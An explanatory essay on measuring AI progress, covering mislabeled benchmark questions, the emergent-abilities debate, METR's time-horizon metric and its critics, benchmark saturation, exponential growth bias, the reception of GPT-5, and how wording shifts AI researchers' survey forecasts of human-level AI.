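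Questions that models fail are also more likely to have a wrong official answer. If 5% of the official answers in a collection are wrong, and a good model fails 5% of the sound questions but 90% of the faulty ones, nearly half of its failures will be on faulty questions. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a set that researchers built from pictures that models got wrong, are mislabeled. To guard against this problem, Kelly and colleagues checked the 251 groups of questions that remained after the test with people, and discarded 115 for ambiguous wording, wrong answers and similar faults. Another AI model reviewed the answers marked wrong on the final questions and judged only 3% of them possibly correct.

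Across 19 kinds of task, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for the models, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The models did worst at tasks such as counting objects and reading text in pictures, which were among the easiest for people. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. One question was about an event that never happened, and three of the four people answered it with the name of a real treaty.

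A researcher could therefore build the opposite test by keeping only questions that nearly every model answers correctly and at least one person has got wrong. People would probably do quite well on it, as the models did on this one, but they would make some mistakes, including some that looked absurd.

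## How the unit of measurement changes the apparent speed of progress

Test designers choose a scoring rule as well as the questions. Depending on the rule, the same series of models can seem to improve abruptly, steadily or hardly at all. Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023, when some abilities of language models seemed to have appeared suddenly.

### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and lists dozens of examples. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they had 13 billion parameters, when their scores jumped. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suspected that its design was the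 cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and three times as many parameters, later beat chance, so the earlier flat scores did not reflect a limit of the method.

If abilities really emerge like this, nobody can predict them by extending a line through the results of smaller models, and a dangerous ability could arrive without warning. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come mainly from how researchers score answers. Kosinski's all-or-nothing rule for the false-belief tasks had the same effect. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets all L digits right with probability p^L.

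The effect is stronger for longer tasks. An example is a 30-step task where one mistake spoils the result, attempted by three successive models that get 90%, 95% and 99% of the steps right.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right out of 30, on average | Attempts with all 30 right | Steps in a row it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27 | 4% | about 7 |
| 95% | 28.5 | 21% | about 14 |
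| 99% | 29.7 | 74% | about 69 |

An observer who counts correct steps can see little improvement in an already good model, while another who counts finished tasks sees the same model go from useless to useful.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of several sizes, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they scored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they used many more test questions, even the smallest models got some answers right, where a shorter test had recorded none. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests with 39 preferred scoring rules. More than 92% of its claimed emergent abilities appeared under two of those rules, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option as the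 most likely.

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models gave the right answers a higher probability as they grew, even while their accuracy stayed near chance. They still called scoring without partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" for the jumps in performance, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues could answer that multiple-choice scoring also involves a threshold. When they scored a family of Google models by the probability given to the correct option, the jumps disappeared.

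Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that other scientists did not think the reply fully dispelled the idea of emergence, and a survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists discontinuities that persist under smoother measures. The formula also takes the accuracy on each step as given, so it doesn't explain why that accuracy rises or predict when it will reach 99%. For most real work, nobody can list the steps beforehand.

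Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reasons to doubt that anything abrupt happened inside most of these models, but a model may still become useful quite suddenly to people who need a whole task done.

### METR's time horizon

The last column of the table resembles the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced for software work in March 2025. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how it works:

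1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them. There are usually about four attempts per task, and METR averages the successful times to get the task's "human time". Where too few people succeeded or no measurement was possible, which was the case for 29% of the 228 tasks, it uses an expert's estimate.
2. Each AI model attempts the same tasks several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
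3. METR fits a curve to each model's results. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, then ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, which is 2^(α/β).

With α = 6 and β = 1, for example, the horizon is 64 minutes. The model would succeed on 73% of tasks that take people 32 minutes and on 27% of those that take 128 minutes. The calculation doesn't include how long the model takes.

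In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the original rate of one doubling about every seven months, the horizon would have reached only about seven hours by then. METR's new estimate is a doubling every 3.6 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 10 a year, compared with about 3.3 at the old rate.

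Estimates of the speed of progress depend heavily on the starting date. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a doubling time for models' time horizons of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These correspond to yearly growth by factors of 3.6, 6.9 and 17. Progress may well have accelerated, but a short period contains few models, so one strong release can shift the estimate.

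The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress appears. In the same update, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, and the doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%, from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same. The estimated time horizon of an early version of GPT-4 dropped from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 138 minutes to 214.

### Half the time or four times in five

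METR also calculates an 80% horizon, because few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model of March 2025, as about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The first published figures for GPT-5 were 137 and 25 minutes. The 80% horizon was about a third of the 50% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about a fifth for GPT-5.

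*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Toby Ord in which a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, much like the model in the 30-step example. According to the paper, this makes the 80% horizon about four times shorter than the 50% horizon. A constant failure rate actually makes it about three times shorter, and makes the 99% horizon about 69 times shorter. If the failure rate were constant for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

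METR does not publish a 99% horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared an equal-risk formula of this kind with METR's curve on a set of mathematical puzzles. The two ranked models similarly, but the paper warns that such horizons summarize one benchmark and are not constants of a model.

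Requiring more reliability shortens the time horizon sharply but hardly changes how fast it grows. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% success rates. If the 80% horizon is 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon, as it was for GPT-5, it is about two and a half doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, an observer who insists on 80% sees the same progress about nine months later.

### Doubts about the horizon

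METR itself has published many of the cautions about its measurements. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, then the best model, at 320 minutes, but its data were compatible with anything from 170 to 729 minutes. METR describes its tasks as "cleaner" than real work, and found that models did worse on messy tasks and when people judged the whole result instead of using an automatic check.

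The November update added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI and that METR's staff considered none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

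Nguyen and Fithian question a statistical assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. When they estimated the relation from the data, they found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so some of the rapid growth just after it may reflect fairly modest improvements. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential trend, and their method does not use the models' release dates.

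Errors in the recorded human times affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that plausible errors could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If people were uniformly slower than METR recorded, every model's horizon would be too short by the same factor, and the growth rate would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would distort the growth rate more. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short, and the true growth would be faster than it looks.

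The day after METR's November update, Naam (2026) made a more sweeping criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. He calculated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compared the same models, the gaps were 33 and 41 times. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations did.

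Naam derived his 26.7-hour figure from another index, not from METR's measurements, and it is almost as long as the horizon METR later measured at 50% reliability. If the 80% horizon is a third to a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's result implies an 80% horizon of roughly five to ten hours. That is still at least 25 times the internal figures, so Naam has found a real difference between checkable tasks and everyday research, even if some internal requests were impossible for anyone. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker because it covers only a few months of one company's data.

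### When a benchmark runs out

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch launched that tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet 量子位 reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress. Tier 4 scores will now stay nearly flat even if AI gets far better at mathematics.

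Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. METR had the same problem in early 2026, when it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model succeeded at so many of the tasks that METR could barely tell how far its ability extended beyond them.

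Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around saturation by joining many benchmarks on one scale. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, which passes through 50% when capability equals difficulty. A computer then looks for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores together. Two models need not have taken the same test, provided that other models link the tests they took. If an old model and a middling one both took an easy test, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard test, the method can compare the old model with the new.

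One study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place the models on a single capability scale, with zero set at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly in a straight line. The capability scores also matched METR's results quite well, with a model's time horizon in minutes equal to about exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58), where C_m is its capability score. By this formula, a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year.

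The next table applies both formulas to a series of models that improves at exactly that rate. The last column uses an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.6 and a slope of 6.

| Year | Rosetta Stone scale | Time horizon | Score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 3 minutes | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.05 | 20 minutes | 4% |
| 2 | 2.60 | 2.5 hours | 50% |
| 3 | 3.15 | 19 hours | 96% |
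| 4 | 3.70 | 145 hours | 99.9% |

Progress is steady on the Rosetta Stone scale, but seems to accelerate sharply when measured by time horizon. Someone who follows only the benchmark sees almost no progress in the first year, a breakthrough in the next two and a stall in the last.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of the columns is the true one, because nobody has a unit of AI capability that works as a degree Celsius does for temperature. If hours were such a unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, at about 5 hours, to Opus 4.6, at about 12, would be a bigger advance than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. The intervals on the Rosetta Stone scale aren't natural units either, because they depend on assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve.

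The measurements are still useful because the order of the models and the dates on which they passed a given level hardly depend on the unit, as with the line from mouse to Einstein. Whether progress is "exponential" does depend on the unit, since a straight line on one scale can be an exponential curve on another. A sudden bend in the trend is more informative because it remains a bend on any smoothly related scale.

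Epoch AI looked for such a bend and found it in three measures, all mainly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. It found no bend in a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, but that measure had little data from before the change. Lewis adds that benchmark makers choose problems with current models in mind, so a bend that appears in two measures at once may come from the tests.

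A high place on the scale also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### How people read growth

Few people study these methods before they see the results. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described AI as getting "twice as good" about every seven months. Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't make it twice as good in any general sense, and corresponds to only about 0.19 units on the Rosetta Stone scale.

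Even people who understand the unit may misjudge the growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series that grew by a constant factor. In one series, a pollution index rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and participants estimated its value five years later, which should be about 22,000. In such tasks it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Neither graphs nor an explanation of exponential growth eliminated the error. Wagenaar and Han Timmers reported in 1978 that showing people more data points did not help either.

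Psychologists and economists now call this exponential growth bias. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that the more people underestimated compound interest, the more they tended to borrow and the less they tended to save. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast found that Americans saw the spread of the coronavirus as closer to a straight line than it was. Instructions on how to avoid the error helped their participants but not those in the 1975 study, so the bias may be easier to correct in some settings than in others.

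On a logarithmic chart, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. This makes the growth rate easier to see, but many people misread such charts. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed Americans the same coronavirus deaths on either an ordinary or a logarithmic chart and asked in which of two weeks more people had died. About 84% answered correctly with the ordinary chart and 41% with the logarithmic one. In a 2018 survey of American ecologists by Menge and colleagues, 93% interpreted graphs correctly when both axes were ordinary and 56% when both were logarithmic. But Sevi and colleagues (2020) found that the type of chart made no difference to Canadians' support for confinement.

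None of these experiments used a chart of AI progress. If their results apply to such charts, people who saw horizons of 1, 10 and 100 hours in successive years would guess far too low for the fourth year, perhaps adding another 90 hours instead of multiplying by ten. On a chart with a linear scale, the first two years would also look nearly flat beside the third, so a viewer might think progress had only just begun.

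The researchers knew the right answer in the experiments because they had made up the rule behind the numbers. But nobody knows how long AI's exponential trend will last, so a person who expects less than the trend implies may turn out to be right.

Experts can also misjudge growth even when they extrapolate it correctly. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, extrapolated the past trend to forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. Within weeks Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts for software much too conservative. By November the best models had reached up to 27 hours, slightly above her original forecast, though on different tasks.

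### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said using it was like talking to an expert with a doctorate in any subject. Many users were disappointed. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport raised the possibility in *The New Yorker* that AI might not get much better.

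The gain looks very different depending on which earlier OpenAI model is used for comparison, so people might have perceived a stall even though the measurements do not show one.

| Earlier model | Its time horizon (GPT-5: 214 minutes) | Its place on the Rosetta Stone scale (GPT-5: 2.65) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.60 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | about 5 minutes | 1.77 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 2.51 |

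GPT-5's time horizon was about 60 times GPT-4's but less than twice that of o3, which was released less than four months earlier. On the Rosetta Stone scale, GPT-5 was 0.14 units ahead of o3. At the trend rate of 0.55 units a year, the expected gain between the two releases was 0.17 units, so GPT-5 was only slightly below the trend.

Frequent small releases could explain much of the disappointment with GPT-5. Its name encouraged people to compare it with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had already released most of the improvement since GPT-4 under other names, including o1 and o3. Lewis makes a similar point by imagining a lab that can release either one greatly improved model or a hundred small upgrades on the way to it. The final ability is the same, but anyone who judges progress by the size or number of releases will get a different impression.

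This explanation works best for people who had used o3. Many others had only used GPT-4o, which was 0.88 units behind GPT-5, so they should have noticed a large improvement. But GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its highest reasoning setting, and many users got faster, weaker answers. Altman said that the software that chose between quick and slow versions broke down on launch day, which made GPT-5 seem less capable than it was. Improvements can also be hard to notice in everyday use, because if GPT-4o already wrote a perfectly good email, its successor could not write a much better one. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing people unlabeled answers from several models and comparing those who had used o3 with those who hadn't.

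Specialists were disappointed for a different reason. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was possible by that August. GPT-5's first published figure was just over two hours, so he concluded that the very fast progress he had considered possible had not happened. But he also calculated that progress was faster than before, with horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer term.

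In *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong, a reader who replied to tdo (2025) drew another limited conclusion. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. The reader took this as strong evidence against a forecast that the growth rate would keep rising and the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. The reader did not expect any model to reach eight times GPT-5's horizon that year. METR's 50% figures are consistent with this view. On its original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5, the best model it measured from late 2025, had about twice GPT-5's horizon. Those who had inferred that AI was hitting a wall were much less accurate. Fifteen months after GPT-5's release, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours, about eight times even the revised figure for GPT-5.

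## How the wording of a question changes researchers' forecasts

AI researchers see more milestones than most observers and better understand what went into them. Since 2016, several teams have asked large numbers of researchers when machines will outperform people at everything. Changing the wording of that question has shifted their answers by decades, more than the answers shifted over a year of dramatic AI progress.

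### The surveys from 2016 to 2023

These surveys are now old. The last one took place in October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, though in early 2026 Sarma and colleagues still called it the most recent large expert survey.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey of researchers from the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers two more surveys, from 2022 and 2023. The 2023 survey added four venues and offered participants $50. The table gives each group's combined forecast of the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do everything better than people.

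| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 524 (20%) | 2060, on an easier definition | not reported |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

Most people who were invited did not reply, so those who did may not be representative. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to take part. But few participants were enthusiasts for the subject, since only 7.6% said they had thought a great deal about when such machines would arrive.

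Grace's surveys also included narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or proving publishable theorems, with 32 in 2016 and 39 in 2023. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to.

For each milestone, a participant gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%, but it may be a year to which no participant gave a 50% chance. For example, if half the participants gave a milestone a 90% chance by 2040 and the other half gave it 10%, the average would be 50% and the headline date would be 2040.

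Zhang and colleagues instead took the median, across respondents, of the numbers that define each curve, because this is less sensitive to extreme answers and there is evidence that it gives more accurate forecasts. The choice of method can shift a forecast by years. In the 2016 survey, averaging the curves gives a 50% chance that AI will outplay professional game testers at every Atari game by 2025, while the median method doesn't reach 50% until late 2033.

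### Every task or every occupation

The first version of the main question defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second defined "full automation of labor" as the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people. In both versions, participants were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. In 2023, Grace and colleagues received 1,714 usable answers to the first version and 774 to the second. The forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

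The 69-year gap is surprisingly large, and it is in the wrong direction, because full automation should be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence. A surgeon's job consists of tasks, including the task of fitting the others together, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do the surgeon's job. Full automation could even come earlier, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

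Different researchers answered the two versions, so the gap doesn't show that individuals contradicted themselves. But participants received their questions at random, so the two groups should have held similar views. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they point out two differences between the questionnaires. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. That seems unlikely to explain much, since a great many participants would have to expect a disruption lasting decades. Before answering the question about occupations, participants also had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated.

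The first version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests two ways people may misread the questions. They may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may answer the question about occupations as if it asked when employers would actually replace their workers.

The second misreading is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation in this survey "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question expressly ruled out that requirement. Language models drafted most of their text, but human researchers checked it.

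The survey's other answers suggest that thinking about particular cases also affects forecasts. Participants put the 50% date for solving a long-standing mathematical problem at 2050, three years after their 2047 date for machines doing every task, including that one. They also put the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than 2047. People seem to give an earlier date for "everything" than for the hardest things they can think of, perhaps because they don't think of those things when asked about "everything".

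When participants named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, the largest group of answers (91) fell under computing and mathematics, the category closest to their own work. The next largest was science. The participants may have been right, but people also know the difficulties of their own job better than those of other jobs.

A new survey could test this explanation by putting the same series of occupations before the question about tasks. If the forecast date then moved most of the way to 2116, the occupations would account for most of the difference.

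Grace and colleagues also tried a third approach, which avoids asking for a date. They asked participants how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. An area that had closed a fifth of the gap in five years would need another twenty at that rate. The median projection from 2023 was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years people gave for every task than to the 93 they gave for every occupation. But the projection covers only the areas in which participants worked, and it assumes a constant rate, although most of them reported acceleration.

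### A year or a probability

A survey can ask within how many years an event has a 50% chance of happening, or how likely the event is to happen within a given period, such as 20 years. The two questions are logically equivalent, so a researcher who answers "20 years" to the first should answer "50%" to the second.

Researchers asked to name a year give earlier dates than those asked to give probabilities. In 2023, the first group's answers put high-level machine intelligence in 2040, and the second group's put it in 2057. The combined forecast of 2047 gives both groups equal weight because nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

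Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019. They report that asking for a year made the forecasts 57% shorter, but the reduction was about 43%. Their regression used logarithms, so the coefficient of −0.570 means the forecasts were multiplied by e^−0.57.

The effect of wording is even larger for people with less relevant knowledge. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study of forecasts about threats to human survival, in which college graduates estimated the risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates almost a million times lower than those who had not.

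### Milestone forecasts and what happened

If researchers' forecasts depend this much on wording, their accuracy on narrower questions is worth checking. Zhang and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts with what had happened by 1 January 2022. The table below lists every 2016 milestone that researchers gave even odds of becoming feasible within six years, plus any others that AI had reached by that date, so that it doesn't show only striking cases.

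| Milestone | Even odds by | By 1 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | not reached |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | reached in July 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | not reached |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 2022 | not reached |
| Outplay professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | reached in March 2020 |

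Researchers' forecasts were nearly right for poker, about five years too late for Atari, and too early for Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult. The laundry forecast was for about the scoring date, and the StarCraft forecast was for a few months later. Robots have probably not met the laundry milestone since then, because they are still slow in late 2026. The StarCraft milestone is stricter than the one AI Impacts dated to 2018, because the machine may see only what a player would see.

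The 2016 forecasts implied that about four of the milestones would be met by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven, and two were met. The 2019 forecasts implied between one and two, and one was met. Researchers showed no clear tendency to expect too much or too little in those years, although with so few results, one could easily go unnoticed. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the 2016 group, who predicted when tasks would become feasible rather than when someone would do them.

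Researchers could misjudge an event even when it was only months away. The 2019 participants gave even odds that AI would master the Atari games by 2024. Five or six months after they answered, DeepMind announced a program that had done so.

For the 2023 survey, a fair selection is the six tasks that participants expected to take more than ten years:

- replicating a machine-learning paper (12 years)
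- working out the physical laws of a virtual world (12)
- wiring a new house (17)
- researching and writing a good machine-learning paper (19)
- routinely proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (22)
- solving a long-standing mathematical problem (27)

None of the forecast dates has arrived, but AI may already have done the task that researchers expected to come last. The question required a machine to solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem without further human input. On a strict reading, the solution to the Riemann hypothesis would not qualify, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude for months. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem may qualify, depending on how much its researchers helped. Even if neither qualifies, the forecast of 2050 now looks far too late.

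The researchers had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem. This order matches how hard the tasks are for people, since many more people have written bestsellers than have solved famous problems. Researchers may assume that tasks harder for people are also harder for AI, as the participants in the experiments did.

### The Olympiad bet

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that he had misjudged the distance in intelligence from village idiot to Einstein. He also mentioned winning a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected smoother progress than Yudkowsky, put the chance that an AI would be able to win a gold medal by 2025 at less than 8%, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and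 Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard.

Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so an observer who had trusted them equally should now favor Yudkowsky's view by at least two to one. This is a modest gain, and it doesn't mean that Yudkowsky had predicted the gold medal. An uninformed guess of 50% would have been much more accurate than Christiano's forecast, and more accurate than Yudkowsky's too unless his "more than 16%" meant more than 50%.

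Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Statements like this may be useful because they make it easier to tell afterwards whether observers have taken a milestone into account, but few observers make them.

Large surveys had been even less optimistic about contest mathematics. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a similar contest for university students, by 2050. Under the median method that Zhang and colleagues used, the 2016 forecast is later than 2050, but the 2019 forecast is 29 years earlier than the 2016 one.

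### Whether milestones moved the general forecast

That change in the Putnam forecast was part of a wider shift. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers brought forward their forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones that Zhang and colleagues compared. Their date for an AI writing a bestselling novel moved almost 25 years closer. This was a real change of mind, because the 2019 wording should have made their dates later. It asked when someone would achieve each milestone and announce it, which can only happen after the milestone becomes feasible.

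When the 2016 and 2019 surveys are analysed in the same way, the general forecast for human-level AI hardly changes, moving from 2058 to 2060. The 2019 survey required machines to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker, whereas the 2016 survey required them to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The lower bar should have produced an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind.

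Zhang and colleagues also asked the 2016 participants the original question again. For the 49 whose answers they could match, the combined 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample is too small to show that these researchers became more pessimistic, but there is no sign that early successes such as poker had made them expect human-level AI sooner. In the main 2019 sample, people who expected the milestones early were not significantly more likely to expect human-level AI early.

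Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year in the previous six. The individual milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The venues added in 2023 don't explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences gave nearly the same answers as the others.

The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime is the obvious explanation, although the survey had no question about why people chose their dates. Researchers may have cared less about any single task than about seeing one system do so many. That would also fit the earlier period, when a program that won at poker could do nothing else.

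The milestone forecasts are also less informative because the method of combining answers can only give future dates. The 2023 survey still included poker and Atari, which Zhang and colleagues had already counted as achieved, and the method gave future dates for these too.

### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Other forecasts have moved to earlier dates since the last large survey. On Metaculus, a website where people make and score predictions, the median forecast for the arrival of a general AI system moved from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues reported early in 2026 that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power centred on the 2030s. They warned that too few forecasts had resolved to check how reliable any of these methods were.

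Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) summarises a 2026 survey of economists that separated what AI can do from how it affects the economy, which participants in the older surveys may have confused. When asked to imagine extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, the economists predicted that in 2050 the economy would be growing by 3.5% a year, compared with 2.4% in 2025, and that there would be about 10 million fewer jobs. Disagreement about AI's capabilities accounted for only 5.2% of the variation in their forecasts, so most of their disagreement would have remained even if they had known exactly how capable AI would become.

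### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its members have published their forecasts several times a year and explained why the forecasts changed.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) nonetheless moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of longer time horizons. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

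According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), by August Kokotajlo's median forecast was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland's range from 10% to 90% probability ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

Their favourite method started from how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made them twice as fast, that the gain over unaided work doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2 doublings. At five months per doubling, the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

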